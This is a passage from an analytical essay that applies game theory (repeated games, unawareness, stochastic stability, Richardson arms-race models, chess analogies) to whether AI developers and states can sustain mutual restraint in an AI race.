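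A new punishment can instead make restraint easier to sustain. If each developer gains the ability to disrupt the other's chip supply, and both earn −3 per round when both do so, the threshold for restraint falls to (5 − 3)/(5 + 3) = 0.25. Developers with a discount factor of 0.4, who could not sustain restraint before, now can. The threat is credible only if neither side could do better by stopping alone. In the original game, a developer could always secure 1 by racing, so the new move must also remove that option. If the hidden acceleration and the punishment both appear, the threshold returns to 0.5.

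### Moves that the players expect

Developers may know about a move long before they can use it. A stochastic game can represent this because the available moves can differ from state to state. Suppose two developers with a discount factor of 0.6 know that the hidden acceleration will arrive with probability a in each round, and that they will both race from then on. The next round of restraint then has a weight of 0.6(1 − a), and restraint holds only if that weight is at least 0.5. Restraint therefore fails today if a is above one sixth, even though nobody can use the acceleration yet.

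Developers can have reason to hold back even before a punishment for cheating exists, if they expect one to become available. A developer that cheats now gains 2 immediately but expects to earn −3 per round once the punishment is available. With a discount factor of 0.4, this prospect can sustain restraint today if the punishment has at least a one-in-six chance of becoming available each round.

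A developer often expects its rival to find some way to speed up, but can't say what it will be. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, represent this with a "virtual move", a placeholder for a move the player cannot describe. The player guesses how the game would continue after the move or, if it can't, guesses only the payoffs. They compare guessing the payoffs to the way chess programs search some way ahead and then estimate the value of the position. They suggest that a country at war might be more willing to make peace if it believed its enemy had some new technology, even without knowing what it was.

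Developers may need only a rough estimate of what an unknown move could be worth. At a discount factor of 0.6, restraint holds against any new acceleration worth up to 6, so they need to know only whether the move's value could exceed that.

### Moves that a player has not thought of

A player may also be unaware of a move, meaning it has never occurred to them that the move exists. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) shows why it isn't enough to delete the move from the game, even though the player can't choose it.

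In their example, two friends want to go to a concert together. She prefers Bach and he prefers Stravinsky. He would like a Mozart concert in a distant town even more, but he can get there only if she lends him her car, which would give her a payoff of 2. If she keeps the car, he can infer that she is going to hear Bach, because only that could give her more than 2, so he goes there too. Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town and he has never heard of it. If she doesn't mention it, he can infer nothing from her silence, so he might go to either of the other concerts. He can't choose Mozart in either case, but he can infer what she will do only when he knows she has kept the car.

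Being unaware of a possibility also differs from giving it zero probability. Heifetz and colleagues describe an expert who advises a decision maker with the same interests and would be heavily penalised for lying. The expert recommends a policy that makes sense only in an unusual situation. A decision maker who knew of that situation but had given it zero probability would realise that it must have arisen and follow the advice. One who had never conceived of it would conclude that the expert was behaving irrationally and ignore the advice. A government might dismiss a truthful warning about a new kind of AI failure for the same reason.

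Halpern and Rêgo extend Nash equilibrium to such situations. Their model includes the true game and every version of it that a player might have in mind. In a generalized Nash equilibrium, each player has a strategy for each version it might believe in, and that strategy is a best reply if the version is correct. They prove that at least one such equilibrium always exists by treating a player with two possible views of the game as two separate players in one larger, ordinary game. If everyone is aware of everything, the concept reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, as *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) explains.

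Merely doubting that a rival has noticed a move can leave both players worse off. In one of Halpern and Rêgo's examples, player A can end the game, which gives both players 1, or hand the choice to player B. B can then choose an outcome worth 2 to A and 3 to B, or one worth 0 to A and 2 to B. Both players know all of these moves, but A thinks there is a probability p that B has overlooked the move that is better for both. A therefore expects 2(1 − p) on average from handing over the choice. If p is more than one half, this is less than 1, so A ends the game and both players get 1, when A could have had 2 and B could have had 3.

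Heifetz and colleagues ask which strategies a player could justify while assuming, as far as possible, that the others are rational too. They avoid equilibrium because, they argue, each increase in awareness comes as a shock, after which the players have no reason to share an expectation about what happens next.

Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, explains that an outcome cannot last if it reveals a move that changes how the players will act next time. Suppose a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She knows of two actions the agent might take, and she would do better by delegating in either case, so she delegates. The agent then takes a third action she didn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. Both players acted rationally on what they knew, and earlier equilibrium concepts all predict this outcome. But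 it cannot last, because the manager now knows about the third action and will do the job herself next time.

Schipper therefore studies a stochastic game in which each state is a different version of the game, with its own record of what each player is aware of. Players never become less aware, and there are finitely many moves to discover, so they must eventually reach a version in which rational play reveals nothing new. Schipper calls such a version a self-confirming game, and proves that rational players can always reach one that has an equilibrium. They may still be unaware of something important. In one example, a player knows of a move that would benefit both, but the other player never takes the step that would reveal it.

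The result depends on assumptions that fit an AI race poorly. It assumes that the list of possible moves is finite and that players consider only the current version of the game, so developers could not use grim trigger from one version to the next. If AI research keeps producing important new moves, an equilibrium may last only until the next discovery. If each round has a 10 percent chance of producing a move that breaks an agreement, the agreement will last ten rounds on average.

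### When the payoffs change

New moves matter largely because they change payoffs, and biologists have studied what happens when payoffs change while players adapt. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) simulated populations of 100 players who played endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemmas with each other. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by C and raised the other player's by B. Each player's strategy set the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round, and players tended to copy those with higher payoffs. With B = 3 and C = 1, most players soon cooperated.

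Stewart and Plotkin then let B and C also change by small random steps, while keeping B equal to 1.25C + 1.75, so that larger benefits came with larger costs. Defectors eventually took over and average payoffs often fell, even though mutual cooperation became more rewarding. When C rises from 1 to 5, for example, B rises from 3 to 8, and the reward for mutual cooperation rises from 2 to 3. Players who already cooperate do better with higher stakes, so higher stakes spread. But B falls from three times C to 1.6 times C, which makes cheating relatively more attractive. The discount factor required for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, C/B, rises from 0.33 to 0.63.

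When Stewart and Plotkin also let exploited players recover part of their lost benefit, the prisoner's dilemma turned into a snowdrift game, which has the same payoff ranking as chicken. Most players then took turns cooperating. Whether cooperation collapses depends on how costs and benefits are linked. Cooperation survived when benefits could rise without raising costs, and became more common when costs rose faster than benefits.

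This suggests a danger for AI developers who cooperate on ever more valuable projects, if each project also increases what a partner could gain by leaving. But the simulated players copied whatever succeeded without looking ahead, whereas a few large developers might foresee the danger and limit the stakes.

Hilbe, Simsa and colleagues (2018) found in *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* that changing payoffs can also help cooperation. Their players also imitated successful strategies, but moved between two prisoner's dilemmas. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by c in both games, and raised the other player's by b₁ in the better game and b₂ in the worse one. Players were in the better game only if everyone had cooperated in the previous round. In simulations, this could produce almost full cooperation even when neither game did on its own.

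The strategy behind this result is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects otherwise. Suppose that c = 1, b₁ = 1.8 and b₂ = 1.2, and that two players using this strategy are cooperating in the better game.

Cooperating for three more rounds pays 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.

A player who cheats once gets 1.8. Both players then defect and get 0, and after that both cooperate in the worse game and get 0.2, so the cheater's total is 2.0.

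From the fourth round on, both paths are the same, so a player doesn't gain by cheating. If b stayed at 1.8 throughout, a cheat would get 0.8 in the third round instead of 0.2, for a total of 2.6, and would come out ahead. In general, players who hardly discount the future can sustain cooperation this way if 2b₁ − b₂ is at least 2c, whereas with an unchanging benefit b they need b to be at least 2c.

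Hilbe and colleagues also tested four-player games with five levels of benefit. Players cooperated most when any defection led immediately to the lowest level, less when the effect was delayed, and least when benefits stayed high whatever they did. Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2019) similarly found in *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* that cooperation can need a much smaller benefit relative to its cost if past actions affect the next game. According to Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023) in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, some stochastic games support cooperation only if players have precise information about the state, meaning which game they are currently playing, while others support it best if players have none.

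In Hilbe and colleagues' model, the next game is equally bad for the player who defected and the one who did not. This resembles an AI accident that leads governments to restrict every developer. But the model leaves out the lead a developer may gain by racing, which would make its own next game better. The prospect of a worse game can support restraint in AI only if that game harms the developer that raced more than the lead helps it.

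### Trading technology for restraint

A leader may be able to give a rival technology in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) models two states that accumulate AI knowledge until one reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later round. In each round, a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both states.

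Under the proposed bargain, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the bargain, both race. While the bargain holds, the leader is certain to win, the laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and both face fewer accidents.

Money would not work as well as sharing technology. If the leader made regular payments, its lead would grow until the laggard could no longer compete, and the leader would then have less reason to keep paying. If it paid everything at once, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to credibly threaten to resume the race.

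When much is at stake and ordinary AI advances are fairly valuable, the bargain works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is the right size. In one of Stafford and Trager's numerical examples, the leader must be exactly two discoveries ahead. If the gap is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is too confident of winning to share. If ordinary advances are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up without any bargain.

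Stafford and Trager also find that sharing can work when the states monitor each other imperfectly. They compare it to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries can build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also contributed to this.

The game ends when one state reaches transformative AI, so the laggard knows exactly how much it will lose. In reality, the winner might gain moves that nobody can yet describe, and a laggard that feared them would want a much better deal. The leader would also have to be careful about what it shared, because sharing an AI system that can do research would give the laggard more than one unit of knowledge. The system could help the laggard close the gap.

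### Using AI to speed up AI research

Hendrycks and colleagues fear an intelligence recursion, an idea similar to I. J. Good's argument in the 1960s about machines able to improve themselves. Stafford and Trager recall Good's argument but add that each further improvement may be harder to achieve. Even a modest acceleration could still upset an agreement.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model of hidden development, each firm has a maximum speed of 1. The table applies the model's formulas to a case where AI-assisted research raises this limit to 2 for both firms, with the same discount rate and profit parameters as before.

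| Top speed | Speed at which the safety threshold rises | Hazard above the threshold | Longest detection lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | None |
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.71 |

In the second row, a firm prefers to race even if its rival responds at once, because each can profit so quickly that the danger no longer deters it. Doubling the hazard makes pacing possible again, but only if each firm discovers cheating almost immediately. If the hazard doubles and AI also doubles the speed of safety work, pacing can survive a longer delay in discovering cheating than it could originally. Firms that pace can then develop faster, so they have less to gain by cheating.

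The effect of this new move therefore depends on whether AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else. The calculation also assumes that both firms get the faster methods at the same time. If only one did, its rival could not keep up in a race, and the threat of retaliation would be weaker.

### Whether two moves are enough

A new research method or a larger data centre often just lets a developer go faster, so a model with only two moves, "race" and "hold back", may be enough. At a discount factor of 0.8, restraint fails only once T exceeds 11, so most discoveries would be too small to end restraint, and a modeller could account for a larger one by raising T.

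If a model of the race uses a fixed set of moves, its payoffs have to reflect whatever those moves leave out. Stewart and Plotkin's players could only cooperate or defect, yet changes in payoffs turned their prisoner's dilemma into another game. Someone still using the original payoffs would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

Some moves also do more than change a developer's speed. Sabotage can take away a rival's progress, and technology sharing can keep a laggard's threat credible. In Stafford and Trager's example with a gap of two, a model without sharing would predict a race that the two states can avoid. A model with only two moves is therefore reasonable for testing whether an existing agreement can withstand somewhat faster development, but poor for finding out which agreements are possible.

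If developers agree to ban particular methods of acceleration, a newly discovered method may fall outside the ban. A limit on how fast capabilities may advance would cover new methods too, provided inspectors can measure the advance whatever its cause. But a developer could still find a better way to hide its progress.

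## Whether an equilibrium survives mistakes and shocks

An agreement between developers can collapse even if nobody discovers a new move, because a team may exceed a limit by accident or an inspector may report a breach that never happened. Even if the agreement is a Nash equilibrium, play may not return to it after such a disturbance.

### Richardson's arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, who studied the causes of the two world wars, described an arms race between two countries with a pair of equations:

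dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the countries' levels of armament, and the left sides are how fast those levels change. The numbers k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how strongly the cost of its own arms restrains it, and g and h measure how hostile it is regardless of arms.

The race is at rest when the right sides of both equations are zero. If ab is greater than kl, the countries return to that point after any disturbance. Suppose a, b, g and h are all 1. If k and l are 0.5, both countries settle at a level of 2, because 0.5 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 0. If a war scare pushes both up to 3, half of the excess disappears within about 1.4 time units. If k and l are 1.2, fear outweighs cost and both levels keep growing. Two countries that start unarmed reach a level of about 32 after ten time units and 268 after twenty.

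A point of rest can also exist without being stable. Let k and l be 1.2 again, but let g and h be −1, which represents goodwill. The point of rest is then a level of 5 for both countries. If both levels rise to 5.1, they keep rising, and if both fall to 4.9, they keep falling until the countries have disarmed.

Slow reactions can destabilize an otherwise stable equilibrium. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, study countries that respond to levels of armament after a delay. With k and l at 0.5 and the other parameters at 1, their formula puts the longest tolerable delay at π/3, or about 1.05 time units. With a longer delay, a small difference between the countries grows into ever larger swings, with the lead alternating between them. They also correct an earlier result by Hill, who had put the limit three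 times too high.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that if reaction times exceed some threshold, peace is impossible even if both sides want it. This depends on their assumption that each country also reacts late to its own level of arms. If each country reacted immediately to its own level and late only to its rival's, the balance at 2 would survive any delay, because the cost of a country's own arms affects it more strongly than its rival's arms do. Their assumption fits delays caused by a slow budget process better than delays caused by a slow intelligence service.

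Richardson believed that people follow "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", so the countries in his equations make no choices. They have no payoffs, so his balance is not a Nash equilibrium. They cannot foresee that their own build-up will provoke a rival, and they cannot offer restraint in exchange for restraint. The model also leaves out the possibility that one country wins or causes a disaster that harms both. In an AI race, x could stand for spending on data centres, which can fall, but it is a poor fit for capability, which never falls in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Developers who saw that k and l had reached 1.2 would have a reason to negotiate, whereas Richardson's countries would keep building.

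### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

In one stag hunt between two developers who do choose whether to race, each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back.

Holding back pays 4p.

Racing pays 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2.

A developer should hold back only if p is greater than two thirds. As in any stag hunt, joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria.

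Suppose many developers play this game and each responds to what the others did in the previous round. If more than two thirds of them hold back, the rest will join them, but if fewer do, everyone ends up racing. An outcome's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. Racing has the larger basin, with two thirds of the possible starting points.

Racing is also risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for a player who thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. Such a player expects a payoff of 2.5 from racing and 2 from holding back. Policy can change this without changing the payoff from joint restraint. If compensation gave a developer that holds back alone a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, the probability of rival restraint needed to make holding back worthwhile would fall from two thirds to one third, and restraint would become risk-dominant.

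Developers who differ in their tolerance for risk may divide into two camps. Suppose half of them hold back if at least 40 percent of the others do, and the other half require two thirds. The first half can then hold back while the second half races, and nobody wants to switch. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives a condition under which such a polarised state is an equilibrium.

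Fudenberg and Koh's race also has two equilibria when the hazard is moderate. In their illustration, the leader is on the safety threshold and 0.1 units ahead of its rival. If the leader races forever, it gets 0.345 times its initial profit per unit of time. Slowing down until the rival catches up yields 0.370 if both then keep pace with safety, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. The leader therefore slows down only if it expects the rival to do the same once it catches up.

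Their pacing strategies specify what to do when something has gone wrong. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader waits for it if waiting is worthwhile. Their formulas give the largest disturbance from which the firms can recover. With the profit parameters used earlier for hidden development and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, a leader on the threshold waits if its lead is at most about 0.29. Two level firms that have overshot the threshold pause until safety catches up only if the overshoot is at most about 0.06. With a larger overshoot, the wait would be so long and dangerous that both prefer to race until disaster.

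Safety takes about 0.12 time units to cover an overshoot of 0.06, or six weeks if a time unit is a year. At a hazard of 0.6, the limit is only about 0.02. Greater danger thus gives firms a stronger reason both to keep an agreement and to go back after an overshoot. But pacing may never begin if the firms are already far above the threshold when they consider it.

### When mistakes keep happening

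After a disturbance that stays within the basin, the group returns to the equilibrium, but several mistakes at once may push it out. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies groups in which players usually move towards whatever currently does better but occasionally make mistakes. Peyton Young published a similar analysis in the same year. An outcome is stochastically stable if the group still spends a substantial share of its time there in the long run as mistakes become extremely rare.

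Suppose twelve developers each play the stag hunt above with all the others. Each responds to the others' last moves, so it holds back if at least eight of the other eleven did. Four simultaneous mistakes are enough to move the group from all holding back to all racing, but it takes nine to move it back.

Joint restraint can withstand any three simultaneous mistakes, but four can tip the group into racing, and it takes at least nine to tip it back. When each developer errs 1 percent of the time, four or more mistakes coincide about once in 215,000 rounds, and nine or more about once in five quadrillion. The group therefore spends nearly all of its time racing, and only racing is stochastically stable. According to the review *Evolutionary games on graphs*, the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-move coordination game is the stochastically stable one under fairly broad assumptions about how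 players adapt.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026) applies the same distinction to populations of AI agents. A group may resist every small invasion by selfish agents and still be displaced after a rare run of mutations. The paper argues that stochastic stability may therefore be the better model of how such populations evolve in the medium run.

With only a few AI companies, the long-run outcome may arrive too late to matter, since an agreement that fails once in 215,000 rounds would outlast any plausible race. But this depends heavily on the error rate. If each developer errs 10 percent of the time, four mistakes coincide about once in 39 rounds, while restoring the agreement still takes about six million rounds.

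The number of players also matters. If there are only two developers and each responds only to the other's last move, one mistake makes them take turns racing, and a second can lead to joint restraint as easily as to joint racing, so racing has no advantage. Racing regains its advantage if they judge each other by a longer record, because each then chooses restraint only if the other has shown restraint in more than two thirds of that record. How players meet can also change the prediction. In *Long-run behavior of games with many players*, each player meets a random opponent. As the error rate approaches zero, the outcome that is better for everyone is stochastically stable, but if the error rate is low and fixed, a large enough group plays the risk-dominant strategy nearly all the time.

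The most serious objection is to the assumption that mistakes are equally likely in every state. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, proved that if error rates can differ between states, suitable rates can bring a group close to any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. They point out that players already earning the highest possible payoff have little reason to experiment, while players stuck in the worse equilibrium have plenty. In the example with twelve developers, restraint would outlast racing if developers erred 10 percent of the time while racing but less than about 0.4 percent of the time while holding back.

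For AI, the difference could also go the other way. A company can easily exceed a limit by accident, or seem to have done so, but it's hard to imagine one pausing its main project by accident. We need to know what the mistakes are, and how often they happen in each equilibrium, to tell which one they favour.

### After a false alarm

In a repeated game, the effect of a mistake depends on how the players respond to it. Suppose two firms have been holding back in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and a discount factor of 0.8. Firm A then wrongly concludes that firm B has raced, and responds as its strategy requires. After that, both firms see each other's moves correctly. Without A's mistake, each would have earned a discounted total of 15 from this point on.

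| Strategy used by both firms | What follows the alarm | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Deters deliberate racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Both race forever | 9 | 4 | Yes |
| Tit for tat | They take turns racing forever | 13.9 | 11.1 | Yes |
| Generous tit for tat (overlooks 15 percent of breaches) | They take turns racing for about seven rounds on average | 14.9 | 11.9 | Yes |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Restraint returns after two rounds | 15.4 | 10.4 | No |
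| Tit for two tats (retaliates only after two breaches in a row) | Nothing | 15 | 15 | No |

Grim trigger is the strongest deterrent but the least robust to errors. If false alarms occur in 5 percent of rounds, an agreement enforced by grim trigger has less than an even chance of lasting 14 rounds. In the simulations in *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), where players move in turn, populations were much less likely to reach cooperation when errors were more frequent.

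More forgiving strategies recover, but they may encourage cheating. Against tit for two tats, a firm that races every other round earns 20.6 instead of 15. According to *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (2010), win-stay, lose-shift avoids the endless cycles that trap tit for tat. With the payoffs used here, though, its single round of punishment lowers a cheating firm's payoff by only 1.6, less than the 2 gained by cheating. Generous tit for tat is a compromise that deters racing only if the firms overlook no more than one breach in six.

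Tit for tat has a subtler weakness. *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) considers players who remember only the previous round and occasionally make errors. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate unconditionally, since retaliating only prolongs a round of defections. But the best reply to unconditional cooperation is to defect every time. So a firm that learns to ignore false alarms may end up ignoring real breaches too.

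*Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) offers a rule that corrects errors and prevents repeated exploitation without random forgiveness. It assumes that players sometimes make the wrong move but always know the payoffs they received, so it does not cover false alarms.

Fixed-length punishments can fail because the firms disagree about when the punishment began. Suppose each firm answers any breach with two rounds of racing. After the false alarm, A starts racing one round before B, so it also stops one round earlier. A then mistakes B's last round of racing for a new breach and starts racing again. B treats that as a new breach in turn, and the cycle repeats, so the firms never return to joint restraint.

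A trusted inspector could prevent this by establishing what had happened. If A accepted that the alarm was false and held back for one round while B raced, both would then return to restraint. A's payoff would be 14.6 and B's 13.6, so A would have no reason to invent an alarm as an excuse to race.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the hazard is constant and moderate, firms can sustain pacing with either grim trigger or the Markov strategies described above. If two firms start level on the safety threshold, both methods support permanent pacing under exactly the same condition. The firms' behavior is the same under both until something goes wrong, after which only the Markov strategies allow them to recover.

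### Threats that the players would not cancel

Firms that can talk may agree to cancel grim trigger's punishment, because it hurts them both. Farrell and Maskin call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never leads to a situation that the firms would both prefer to replace with another situation from the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because both firms would rather return to cooperation than carry out the punishment.

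The solution is a punishment that benefits the victim. For example, the firm that raced must hold back for one round while its rival races, and then both hold back again. If the offender refuses, the punishment moves to the next round.

Racing once pays 5 + 0.8 × 0 + 0.64 × 15 = 14.6, which is less than 15.

Accepting the punishment pays 0 + 0.8 × 15 = 12.

Refusing for a round pays 1 + 0.8 × 12 = 10.6.

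The offender therefore accepts the punishment. The victim expects 5 + 0.8 × 15 = 17 from carrying it out and only 15 from forgetting the breach, so it will not agree to forget. This threat is renegotiation-proof and restores restraint quickly, but it requires a discount factor of at least two thirds, compared with one half for grim trigger.

AI developers could copy this arrangement by making whoever broke the agreement stop until the other had caught up. But the offender would have to trust its rival to stop once it had caught up. And if even a small lead could become permanent, holding back alone for one round might hurt the offender far more than it does here. The punishment also works only if both sides agree on who broke the agreement.

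### Arms-race stability and first-strike stability

Nuclear strategists say a balance has arms-race stability if neither side has a strong reason to build more or better weapons. It has first-strike stability if neither side would gain by attacking first, even in a crisis.

A military balance can end a build-up without removing the incentive to strike first, and it can also do the reverse. Suppose two states each keep 100 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a state that fires all 100 destroys only 50 of its rival's missiles and has none left. If each missile carries four, the attacker can destroy all 100 with 50 missiles and keep the other 50. A treaty that limits both states to 100 missiles may end the build-up in either case, but with four warheads per missile, each state still has a strong reason to strike first. Conversely,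 two states with well-hidden submarines may keep building more of them even though neither could gain by attacking.

Richardson's condition concerns only the arms build-up, and scholars disagree about whether arms races lead to war. Similarly, we can infer little about the danger of attack from a limit on AI capabilities. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, a state might keep to such a limit and still sabotage its rival early because it fears that sabotage will soon stop working.

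The table compares the main kinds of model by the tests they pass. None of the first six includes a first strike.

| Model and outcome | No gain from departing alone | Recovers from one disturbance | Lasts when mistakes recur | Survives renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson's balance, with ab > kl | Does not apply | Passes, unless reactions are too slow | Passes if the shocks are small | Does not apply |
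| Safety level chosen once, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model | Passes | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Joint restraint in the stag hunt | Passes | Passes within its basin | Fails with many players and equal error rates | Passes |
| Restraint under grim trigger | Passes if δ is at least 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Restraint with a punishment that benefits the victim | Passes if δ is at least two thirds | Passes if both agree who broke the agreement | Untested | Passes |
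| Pacing under Fudenberg and Koh's Markov strategies | Passes if the hazard is high enough | Passes after a small lead or overshoot | Untested | Untested |
| Restraint under threats of sabotage | Passes if the threat is credible and likely to succeed | Untested | Untested | Untested |

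## Where comparisons with chess and blitz chess fail

The economist Thomas Schelling (1967), in *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs*, objected that chess has the wrong payoffs for a model of strategy. In chess, one player's gain is always the other's loss, and hardly any military rivalry is like that. Comparing the AI race to a chess game has the same problem.

Serious writers on AI seldom use chess as a model of the race. AI researchers have mostly used it as a testbed because it has clear rules and great depth (McShane 2025, *LLM chess*). The board game Go played a part in the rivalry itself. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and more than 280 million people in China watched. An Asia Society article compares the Chinese reaction to the American reaction to Sputnik, though the Chinese reaction was somewhat milder.

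AI Impacts, a research group, uses a chess tournament to question whether AI developers are really in a race. Everyone at a tournament may be playing chess, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are making a mistake. Likewise, the fact that many developers are moving fast does not show that speed is in their interest. In a stag hunt, for example, they may race only because each expects the others to. AI Impacts worries that people who assume there is a race will use it to justify placing heavy burdens on others, and will give up on coordination.

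In blitz chess, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game. AI developers also make important decisions in a hurry, so the comparison is worth testing, although no prominent writer seems to defend it.

### Looking ahead and gaining time

Chess has two players with strictly opposed interests, who take turns, see the whole board and follow fixed rules. Each game is finite and begins from the same position. In any game like this, either one player can force a win or both can force at least a draw. In principle, one could find out which is true of chess by working backwards from every possible final position. Chess has far too many positions for that, so players look some moves ahead and judge the resulting positions.

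Considering how a rival will reply is useful in an AI race too. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a developer that looks only at the current round will prefer to race, but it may prefer to hold back once it takes its rival's reply into account.

Chess players also learn the value of a tempo, a single turn gained or lost. Suppose each player has a pawn four moves from the far side of the board, where it will become a queen. The player who moves first gets a queen one turn earlier. If that queen can stop the other pawn, the extra turn decides the game, but if both pawns get through, it may be worth nothing. In some positions, a player would even rather not move at all, because every legal move makes things worse.

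A lead of a few months in AI matters only if the leader can do something decisive with it, and Hendrycks and Khoja disagree with Delaney and Wildeford about whether it can.

### Where the rules of chess mislead

The most serious mismatch is that chess players have nothing to gain from joint restraint. To see how this affects a race, suppose each developer in the repeated prisoner's dilemma subtracts a fraction of its rival's payoff from its own. If the fraction is 0, the developer cares only about its own results, and if it is 1, the developer cares only about being ahead, as in chess.

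| Fraction of rival's payoff subtracted | T | R | P | S | Discount factor needed for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | −3.75 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 | −5 | 1 |

In the last row, joint restraint is worth no more than joint racing, so grim trigger fails for any developer that discounts the future at all. At a discount factor of 0.8, restraint survives as long as the fraction is at most about 0.55. The chess comparison therefore fits states that care mainly about relative power better than companies that care mainly about profit. But a shared catastrophe would leave both sides worse off, however much they care about who is ahead.

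Chess also leaves out the danger of mutual harm. Schelling points out that deterrence, surrender, escalation and arms control have no meaning when interests are strictly opposed. No outcome in chess hurts both players, so neither can threaten one. The forum post *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* therefore describes games of pure opposition as relatively harmless and attributes nuclear threats to games in which rivals share some interests.

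Some parts of a larger rivalry do resemble chess, and Schelling gives code-breaking and hiding from a search as examples. An AI developer protecting its models from thieves is in a similar contest, since it and the thieves have no common interest. Schelling adds that a local contest stops being one of pure opposition if the two sides expect to bargain later and can make their later behaviour depend on how they act now. This would apply to most dealings between large AI developers.

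Chess also has only two players, so anything that hurts one helps the other. Suppose each AI developer's chance of winning is proportional to its strength, and one of them can give up a fifth of its strength to halve a rival's. Against a single equal rival, this raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 62 percent. If there is a third developer of equal strength, the attacker's chance rises only from 33 to 35 percent, while the third developer's rises from 33 to 43 percent. With several developers, an attack may therefore mainly benefit a developer who took no part in it.

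Chess players see every move as soon as the opponent makes it, so they need no inspectors and nobody can build a secret lead. Kriegspiel, a variant in which players cannot see each other's pieces, removes this advantage. Shapley (1987), in *The Invisible Chessboard*, explains that a kriegspiel player sees only half of what an onlooker sees, but also remembers past moves, announcements and inferences. (This is the same Lloyd Shapley who introduced stochastic games.)

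Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see each other's pieces, is closer to AI development, where developers must also guess what their rivals have built. But a kriegspiel player never benefits from letting the opponent see more, because the extra information can only help the opponent play better. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that has stopped wants its rival to know as soon as possible. The comparison with kriegspiel therefore leaves out the reason developers might welcome inspection.

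Taking turns also changes the outcome of some games. In the stag hunt with T = 3, R = 5, P = 1 and S = 0, two developers who choose at the same time may both race out of mistrust. If one chose first and the other saw its choice, the first would hold back, because its rival would then prefer 5 to 3 and hold back too. In chicken, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 0 and S = 1, the first to choose would race, and its rival would hold back because it prefers 1 to 0. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would still race. A model with chess-like turns would thus make cooperation look too easy in the stag hunt and give the first mover an unrealistic advantage in chicken, because AI developers work at the same time and can often reverse a decision. They also choose how fast to go, whereas a chess player can't move twice in a row or skip a turn.

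The rules of chess are fixed, while AI research keeps giving developers new moves. Chess also has an arbiter, who makes players take back illegal moves. But a developer that breaks an agreement usually keeps what it built in the meantime, so its rivals have to arrange their own enforcement.

Only the final result of a chess game counts, so any sacrifice, even of a queen, is worthwhile if it leads to a win. An AI race has no agreed finish line. Developers earn profits along the way, and people harmed by a careless release remain harmed even if its developer later wins.

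Chess players can start a new game after a defeat, so a player who takes wild risks and wins 60 games out of 100 has done well. An AI developer that takes a 5 percent risk of irreversible disaster with each of 20 systems has only a 36 percent chance of avoiding disaster altogether, and if disaster happens, it cannot apply what it learned to the next system.

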